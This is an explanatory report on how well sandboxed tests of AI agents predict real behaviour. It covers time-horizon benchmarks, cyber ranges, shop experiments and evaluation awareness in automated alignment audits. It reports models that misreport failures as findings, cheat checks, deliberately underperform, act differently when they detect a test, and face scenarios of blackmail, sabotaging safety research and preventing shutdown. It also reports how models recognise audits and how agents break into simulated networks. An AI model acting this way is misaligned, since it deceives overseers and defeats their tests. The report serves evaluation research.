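By 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the most capable models. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Above 16 hours, the curve extends past most of the data, much as the Maryland team's curves did past its deepest tank.

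METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

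The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

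Accumulating errors can explain only part of why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. But that agent should succeed occasionally at nearly every task close to its horizon, and METR found a different pattern for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success depended heavily on the particular task.

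METR also warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. Real jobs often involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The human times come from professionals who were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

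### Developers at work

In 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly assigned when experienced software developers could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the models of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19%. The same models were setting records on tidy tasks at the time.

The trial was a useful warning against reading a test score as a gain in productivity, but its figure comes from tools that are now far out of date. It also measured something different from the time horizon. A developer working with a model has to write requests, wait, and check the answers, so an agent could become better at working alone without making an expert faster.

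METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned researchers either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each researcher had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Because all participants did the same task, differences between tasks cannot explain the result, but the result may not hold for other work. The goal was also to reduce a script's running time, which a computer can measure exactly, and goals of that kind suit AI models best. Every participant had a model, so the pilot shows progress between models and cannot be used to update the 19% figure.

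### The same code judged twice

Automatic scoring can make test results differ from results in real work, even when a test has the right length and complexity. METR investigated whether maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, would accept code that had passed the automated checks in SWE-bench. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that the maintainers rejected half of this code because it was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

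This cannot be a scale effect, because the repair, the codebase and the agent's working time were the same under both judgements, and only the standard differed. In other follow-up work, METR similarly found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by algorithm. A developer can use the automated checks to find out whether an agent can repair a fault, but needs the maintainers' verdict to find out how much review the agent will save.

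### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on projects from real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

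When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched a professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

The Center for AI Safety's later tests used better models, but they also gave agents stronger harnesses and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Each project could take up to 24 hours. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to a weak set-up.

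The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

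In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this. Agents are still weak at using such programs, and the AI judge shared some of this weakness with the agents it was grading. Its good match on the earlier models proves little, because the Center for AI Safety had tuned it on them.

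The index also records how long each professional worked, so it can be used to check whether human time is a good measure of scale. Agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer, whereas they should have fallen if the time horizon applied to freelance work in general. Because agents failed most projects, a modest decline would have been hard to see, but there was no sign of the steep fall found in software tasks.

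The Center for AI Safety gives examples in which the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A skilled person can sometimes transcribe music quickly when current models can't do it at all, while models can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Hours of human work are therefore a reasonable unit within software but a poor one across professions, just as days are a poor unit for comparing algae with marsh grass, which grows and reproduces much more slowly.

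### Work that calls for judgement

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

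*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The remaining 35% of the standards may also be harder to meet. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

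Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered is a sensible way to find what they still can't do, but it makes the average score a poor record of progress, because the score can stay level while models take over more and more of the job.

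Agents show similar weaknesses on longer projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time, but the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains. With a budget that large, the agents are unlikely to have failed merely because the testers stopped them too soon. However, the comparison covers only one human invention, and perhaps an unusually good one.

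Sandboxes can reproduce some of this complexity. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, with changing responsibilities and organisational rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models stayed below 20%. The best agents can therefore handle many long and varied days, but an employer could not yet leave one unsupervised for a week. If each day were independent, an agent that completed 69.6% of days would complete five in a row only about 16% of the time.

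Better models may close this gap too, as they have closed much of the gap on freelance projects. But testers cannot rely on better models to make up for missing context. An experienced employee knows why a colleague rejected last month's plan and which client dislikes surprises. An agent in a nine-hour simulation can learn such things only if the designers included them.

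## What the walls of a sandbox leave out

The wall of an experimental tank affects the result because algae grow on it and because it blocks exchange with open water. Such influences from the boundary of a test are called edge effects. The boundary of an AI agent's sandbox is less visible. It lies wherever the designers have removed a real component, such as a customer or a security guard, or replaced it with a simpler one.

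### Wall and water

How much the growth on a tank's wall matters depends partly on the ratio of wall area to water volume. A cylindrical tank of radius r and depth z has a side wall of area 2πrz and a volume of πr²z, so the ratio is 2/r. A deep tank has as much wall per litre as a shallow one of the same width.

Among the Maryland tanks, types A and E were equally deep, but A held 0.1 cubic metres and E held 10. A's radius of about 0.18 metres gives 11 square metres of wall for every cubic metre of water, and E's radius of about 1.8 metres gives 1.1 square metres. A hundred times as much water therefore reduced the wall's influence only tenfold, because at a fixed depth the radius grows with the square root of the volume.

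Ecologists usually keep a tank's proportions when they make it bigger, so they gain even less from the added volume. The radius then grows with the cube root of the volume, and a hundredfold increase in volume reduces the wall area per litre by a factor of only 4.6. A tank with the median volume of 1.7 cubic metres and the usual proportions has about 4 square metres of wall per cubic metre.

A larger tank reduces the relative influence of what grows on its walls, but it does not replace what the walls keep out, such as the nutrients that never reached the huge enclosure in Blelham Tarn. A boundary can also let some things through and block others. The filtered estuary water that Petersen and colleagues added to their tanks each day could bring in dissolved nutrients but few living things.

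Sandboxes have both kinds of edge effect. A file left over from an earlier attempt resembles algae on the wall, because it exists only inside the test and may matter less when the agent has plenty of other material to work with. A missing colleague is like the missing nutrients, because adding more files won't make up for the absence. Software has no equivalent of 2/r, the ratio of wall area to volume, so testers have to work out what each missing component would have done.

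### Four kinds of gap

Robotics engineers have long dealt with machines that work in simulation and fail in the real world, a problem they call the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that AI agents have the same problem and that researchers are treating it as new. They define the gap as G = ψₛ − ψᵣ, where ψₛ is the agent's score in simulation and ψᵣ its score on the same measure in the real environment. If higher scores are better, G is positive when the sandbox was too easy and negative when it was too hard.

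To find the source of a gap between a sandbox and deployment, researchers can use the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It specifies what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment changes after each action, and what reward the agent receives. A sandbox can differ from deployment in any of these four.

An agent's observations differ from those in the test when real users write in ways the test did not include. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which users could write in several languages, but the software tools expected values in a fixed form, such as English words. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a Chinese value that the tool could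 not use. GPT-5 made more errors in English than three of the other four models but the fewest in Chinese, so the English test would have been a poor basis for choosing a model for users who write in Chinese.

The available actions can differ too. In a test, each tool tends to have a distinct purpose, while a real company may have several that overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest adding decoy tools with the right tool's name but an empty or incorrect description of its inputs, to test whether an agent chooses by name alone.

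Simulated environments also tend to respond immediately and without faults, whereas real services sometimes time out or return incomplete responses. A tester can imitate this by making the agent's first request fail, then check whether the agent recovers.

A test's rewards differ from those in real use when the test counts only correct answers but users also care about cost and delay. In such a test, an agent that calls an expensive service ten times scores as well as one that calls a cheap service once. There was a similar gap in the coding tests, where maintainers often rejected repairs that had passed. Liu and colleagues report that, in experiments that disturbed agents' tools in various ways, changes to the reward did the most damage.

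Their paper is mainly a research agenda, and it gives detailed figures only for the language example. One remedy it borrows from robotics is to vary the simulated conditions at random, so that an agent can't come to depend on any of them. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to vary.

### Attacks on a network that nobody is watching

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or AI agents attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges. AISI built the first, The Last Ones, to imitate a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, is for attacks on industrial control systems and has seven steps.

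In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the range was easier to attack than a typical company because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already gained access to.

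AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The higher score is evidence of greater ability, but the test still didn't measure performance against defenders, because the range had none. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that its evidence did not show how models would perform against "defended enterprise systems".

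Cooling Tower, a range meant to measure a model's ability to attack industrial equipment, had the opposite problem. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about that ability. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added an AI defender that watched the network while Claude Opus 4.6 attacked it. The attacker was told to be stealthy, but it scanned ports, guessed passwords and set off many alerts, which the defender noticed easily. Noticing the attack was not always enough, since the strength of the defence also depended on the scenario and on what the defender did next. In The Last Ones, the agent would not have been penalised for the same noisy attack.

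AISI then built harder ranges, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far. Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to hold for much longer.

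The agents started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research part of the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, the latter at a cost of $168. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

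These results show that AI agents can succeed against more than weak defences. Each machine at Zero Energy ran software that could detect or block an attack automatically, but the company had no security team, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. Fifteen hours is a long time for an agent to work undisturbed inside a company that does have such a team. A range without defenders is also a poor place to test whether the newest models would make as much noise as Opus 4.6 did.

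Zorz lists other differences between Zero Energy and a real company. The table shows the likely direction of each one's effect, inferred from what the missing component would have done.

| Difference from a real company | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| No security team or response to incidents | Easier |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login details, turned off | Easier |
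| A router fault that let agents bypass the outer machines | Easier |
| No old or forgotten systems | Harder |
| No person guiding the agent, and a limited budget | Harder |
| No real users | Easier, as nobody notices anything odd, but also harder, as there is nobody to trick |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

AISI turned off Credential Guard because it did not work well on virtual machines that run inside other virtual machines. Its absence is therefore an artifact of the enclosure, like the algae that grow on the walls of an experimental tank. The router fault was accidental and let agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. A real company may well have a faulty router, but AISI had meant to test how agents cope without that advantage.

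AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

Testers can avoid some of these omissions by using real systems. The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. These challenges involve finding unknown flaws in products, which is a different task from moving through a company's network, so the results don't contradict the model's perfect score on Zero Energy. But they show that the model had limits that Zero Energy was too easy to reveal.

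For two weeks, AISI's staff used several models to look for faults in a staging version of the institute's own research platform, a copy on which engineers can try out changes. They found a cloud setting that let attackers impersonate other users, along with several other real problems. The exercise included the cloud services that Zero Energy lacked, and nobody had planted the faults. But the staff worked with the models to find and repair weaknesses, so the exercise did not test whether a model could break in alone and unnoticed.

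Leaving people out of a simulation also distorts tests of AI defenders. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists who train agents to protect networks. If the simulated attackers are too simple or predictable, the defender learns tactics that fail against real ones. If the simulation has no ordinary users, the defender may learn to keep attackers out by disrupting everyone's work. Hicks and colleagues add that poor simulation can make the defender's task harder than necessary.

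### Lamps that take a moment to go dark

Leaving out something much smaller than a security team can change a result. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results from a smart-home simulator held in a real home. The team ran the same commands in both and pointed a camera at the real lamps, after checking that the camera could tell on from off.

All 240 lamp trials passed in the simulator. In 42 of them, the camera showed the real lamp in the wrong state at the moment of the check. This happened only when the command was to switch a lamp off, because a real lamp takes a moment to go dark, while the simulated lamp was already off when the check came. The failures lasted less than a second, and all 240 trials passed once the lamps had settled.

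Zhan and colleagues call a simulated pass that fails in the real world a false clearance. They define its risk as the probability of a real failure given a simulated pass, which here is 42/240, or 17.5%. This measure can reveal errors that don't show up in Liu and colleagues' G. If a simulator wrongly passes ten trials and wrongly fails ten others, the average scores in the simulator and the real home are equal, so G is zero even though the simulator is wrong about 20 trials.

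The brief failures don't matter to someone who wants a dark bedroom, but they do matter to an agent that checks a device after a tenth of a second and bases its next step on the result. Zhan and colleagues used lamps because a failure does no harm, though they point out that people also plug heaters into smart sockets.

The 240 trials followed fixed plans, so the errors came from the simulator rather than from an agent's choices. The same pattern appeared when an AI agent chose the actions. The simulator marked all 32 of that agent's trials as passes, but the camera recorded brief failures in 12 of them.

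Zhan and colleagues replayed 160 trials in a second simulator, but its clock was too coarse for the shortest delay, so it could be used to check only 120 of them. It passed all 120, as the first simulator had, even though the camera had recorded a failure in 21. Like the sealed bottles of lake water, the two simulators agreed because they left out the same thing.

At two other sites, an office and a second home, 200 trials produced no false clearances. The systems there reported a lamp change only after the device had confirmed it, so their reports were reliable. However, the cameras at these sites could not time events to a fraction of a second, so the trials could not have revealed the kind of failure seen in the first home.

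The errors were regular enough for the team to predict. It used the earlier trials to estimate how often each kind of simulated pass failed in the real home, then applied those estimates, unchanged, to a new arrangement in which a door sensor controlled a lamp. The forecasts beat a simpler method in all 11 sessions, but a plain record of each device's past delays beat the forecasts in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. A tester who can make some measurements in the real home may therefore not need to repeat every trial there, though this evidence comes from a single home.

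Timing can also make a simulator too strict. Zhan and colleagues cite an experiment in which the first simulator's developers waited three seconds before grading, which raised one agent's success rate with lights from 44% to 62%. Some of the agent's failures had occurred because the grader checked too soon.

### A shop with real customers

Vending-Bench, which the AI testing company Andon Labs published in February 2025, leaves out people. The agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from price, season, weather and day of the week.

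Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. The model's results varied greatly between runs. In one bad run, it acted as if stock had arrived when it had not, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

In March and April 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes. It offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, the agent began stocking metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

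None of this could happen in Vending-Bench, where customers only buy or don't buy. They can't haggle, plead for a discount or ask for something absurd, so an agent that is too eager to please loses nothing by it. The simulation was too easy in this respect. The office may have been unusually hard, however, because its customers knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed finding out what it would agree to, which ordinary shoppers have less time to do.

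The suppliers in Project Vend were less real than the customers. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the shelves. The agent could not send email to the outside world. Project Vend therefore tested how the agent handled real customers, but gave much less evidence about how it would handle a supplier who wanted to cheat it.

The two experiments used different models and tools, and the shop's first trial was a single run, so the difference in profit cannot measure the effect of real customers. The individual sales are better evidence, because Anthropic could trace particular losses to conversations that had no counterpart in the simulation.

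Anthropic later gave newer models better records of customers and costs, and made them check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The shop then largely stopped losing money, though employees could still persuade the agent to go along with bad ideas. Some of the first shop's trouble therefore came from lacking tools and procedures that a human shopkeeper would have had.

Andon Labs also changed its simulation, based on its experience running real vending machines. Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, adds late deliveries, suppliers that try to exploit the agent, and unhappy customers who demand refunds.

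## When the agent can tell that it is being tested

Even if a sandbox reproduced every detail of deployment, its results could be a poor guide to how an agent will behave there if the agent works out that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model says so.

Researchers who study people can sometimes avoid this problem by running experiments whose subjects don't know they are taking part. Making an AI agent's surroundings more realistic may not be enough to hide a test, because the task itself can reveal it. An agent that is about to be shut down by its employer, and just then finds proof of a crime in the employer's files, has reason to suspect a test even if every file is genuine.

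*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers can't assume a model will always look safer when it knows it is being tested. A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In 2026, some agents mistook the real internet for a simulation. In a test of ability, a model may deliberately do worse than it can, or cheat by using what it knows about the test.

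Evaluators have already set results aside because a model appeared to recognise the test. In 2025 Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The company said the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the tests, so it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

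### What a model says and what it can tell

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's answers and written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that is better at spotting tests may still mention them less often. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the models reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet when AISI asked the models directly, Opus was slightly better at picking out the tests. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its full reasoning.

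Heidari and colleagues studied six open models and found a pattern in each model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, that partly separated test questions from real users' messages. They then compared this internal signal with what the models wrote. Across individual prompts, the correlation never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness of being tested.

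Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. They then rewrote one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65 points. The behaviour therefore persisted without detectable mentions of a test, though the researchers had deliberately trained it into these models.

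The other approach is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and from real use, with up to five questions about each. A transcript's score was the share of answers in which the model judged it to be a test. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families.

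Li and colleagues treat the rate at which models identify tests when asked as an upper bound on the rate at which they do so unprompted, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. This holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 almost never classed some bug-fixing transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but it usually did when asked where they came from.

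Auditors often use a related measure, the realism win rate. A model sees a test transcript and a real one and picks the more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test, so it would be 50% if the model couldn't tell them apart. If the model chose by comparing the scores it would give each transcript alone, the win rate would equal 1 − AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.89 would mean a win rate of 11%.

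A model's judgments of realism can change with how the transcripts are presented. Menon and Aranguri (2026), in *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, had two models rate the realism of ten audits and ten real conversations one at a time. No audit scored higher than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%, meaning that the audit would never be picked as the more realistic of a pair. When the same models saw the transcripts in pairs, the win rate was 28 to 45% for Sonnet 4.5 and 4 to 7% for Opus 4.5. Sonnet was also much more likely to pick an audit when it was shown second, and this order effect moved its win rate by 30 to 43 points. Testers should therefore show every pair in both orders and should not draw strong conclusions from small differences between studies.

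### How an automated audit works

Many tests of how a model behaves under temptation are automated audits, in which other AI models run the test. Most of this research uses Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic.

An audit starts with a seed instruction, which describes what to test. For example, a seed might ask for a debugging task that includes a check that can't be passed and an order not to change the checks, to see whether the model under test, called the target, cheats. A second model, the auditor, reads the seed and makes up a setting. It writes the target's standing instructions, decides which tools the target has, and plays the user.

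When the target tries to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents and returns them as if they came from a real computer. The exchange continues for a set number of turns. The auditor can usually rewind the conversation and try another approach, for instance if the target refuses or says that it is in a test. Finally, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it for misbehaviour, stated suspicion of being tested and other qualities.

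Anthropic ran about 4,100 such sessions on Claude Mythos 5.1, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. In some sessions the model had real tools on isolated computers, and some began from records of real work inside the company. Anthropic used those records sparingly, partly because they contain an older model's output, which a new model would not have produced. It also warned that flaws in its sandboxes can alert a model to the test and change its behaviour.

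An auditor that improvises a whole company tends to make mistakes. Souly and colleagues found that Petri's auditor could give the target suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results, or play the user unconvincingly.

### Real tools and strange tasks

AISI tried to fix this by copying the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. To find out how models still recognised the audits, Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the environment from that of the task. They summarised real coding sessions by AISI staff and had the auditor recreate the tasks. Most models did no better than chance at telling the copies from the originals, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when a task gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could still identify the test. In their explanations, they often mentioned the high stakes.

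In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in debugging audits with an impossible check. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the library alone. Rewriting the seed to make the story more plausible raised it to 15%, and using both raised it to 19.3%.

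A survey of open models, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, also attributes awareness to how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. Some of this awareness may be impossible to remove, because many situations that worry safety researchers have rarely or never occurred in deployment.

### Drafts, critiques and a real harness

Robert Kirk and colleagues further improved AISI's coding set-up for a 2026 study of whether models would sabotage safety research. Some models still voiced suspicion in 17 to 21% of those audits, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which tests two more remedies.

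One method, called critique refinement, improves the auditor's actions one by one. In the main version, the auditor drafts four possible actions before each turn, such as four versions of a user's message. A separate copy of the target model reads each draft and explains what makes it look like part of an audit. The auditor then revises the draft, and a copy of the target chooses whichever of the two versions looks more like deployment. After two such rounds for each draft, the four resulting drafts are compared in pairs, and only the overall winner enters the conversation.

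The other remedy is a deployment harness called DISH. The target runs inside the real Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, depending on which company made it, and DISH intercepts the messages between that software and the target. The target receives the instructions, tool definitions and reminders it would have in real use, but the auditor can still invent what happens.

The team tested critique refinement on 149 seeds and the harness on a separate set of 24 coding seeds, half of them rephrasings of the others. The table gives the realism win rates.

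| Target model | Standard audit | With critique refinement | Standard coding audit | With real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

All of these rates are far below 50%. Even in the best case, Sonnet 4.6 picked out the audit in about three of every four pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 94 of 100. The gains with the harness were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the harness with four rounds of critique gave the highest rate for every model, but only 9% for GPT-5.5.

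Weaker models are easier to fool. In a variant of the experiment, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked standard audits as more realistic than real conversations 66% of the time, and refined audits 83% of the time. A win rate depends on both the audit and the model judging it, so a tester can't assume that an audit's realism, measured on an old model, holds for a new one.

Critique refinement reduced stated suspicion, though GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with. The harness alone left suspicion roughly unchanged. The team checked its judge of stated suspicion against human labels on 65 transcripts, but did not check the model judgements behind the realism win rate or the other scores against human labels.

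Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated AISI's experiment with ordinary work, starting each audit with the first message of a real coding session and comparing the result with the original session. The best single remedy still left the win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so strange tasks can't be the only sign that a session is an audit. AISI's near-chance result came from older models and different transcripts, and either could explain the difference. The auditor still invented most of what followed the first message, whereas replaying real conversations can bring awareness of being tested close to the rate seen in real use.

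### Realism at the expense of the seed

As the audits became more realistic, they followed their seed instructions less closely. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score this adherence from 0 to 1, and the score fell for all four models under critique refinement. The drop was modest for three models, but for GPT-5.5 the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

The seed describes the treatment, the pressure or opportunity whose effect the tester wants to see. A critic that objects to anything unusual will tend to remove the treatment, because it is often the least lifelike part of the audit. Similarly, an ecologist testing how phosphorus affects a tank of lake water would learn less about phosphorus if she kept reducing the dose to make the water look natural.

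The team measured this tradeoff by varying the two parts of the procedure separately on Sonnet 4.6. More rounds of critique gave the largest gains in realism but steadily weakened adherence to the seed. More drafts without critique hardly improved realism. Using both raised realism more slowly than critique alone but preserved more of the seed, so the team used both in its main experiment.

GPT-5.5's audits drifted furthest. When Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 in one role at a time, adherence recovered only when Opus wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 had taken the audit's purpose into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus. This test used only ten seeds, but it suggests that a critic that keeps track of the audit's purpose would preserve more of the treatment. Opus also refused more often to give feedback on high-stakes actions, which protected the seed but made the audits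 somewhat less realistic.

Realism still improved among the seeds whose adherence had hardly fallen, so drifting off the subject does not explain the whole gain. But the team could identify those seeds only after running the audits, and those seeds may have been the easiest to make realistic.

Testers could instead spend the extra computing on longer audits. The team let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several attempts, for a roughly similar amount of computing. For the three models tested this way, the worst attempt contained more misbehaviour than the refined audit but was much less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic attempt had a win rate of only 18%, against 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. Long audits are therefore better for finding out whether a model can misbehave at all, and refined audits are better when the tester worries that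 the model is behaving differently because it can tell it is being tested.

### Why misbehaviour rose in three models and fell in GPT-5.5

With critique refinement, the judges' scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. The audits of all four models had changed in the same way, becoming longer and more gradual, with less blunt harmful requests. Judging by the transcripts, the scores probably moved in different directions because the models responded differently to these new situations, not because the first three had been behaving better in audits they recognised.

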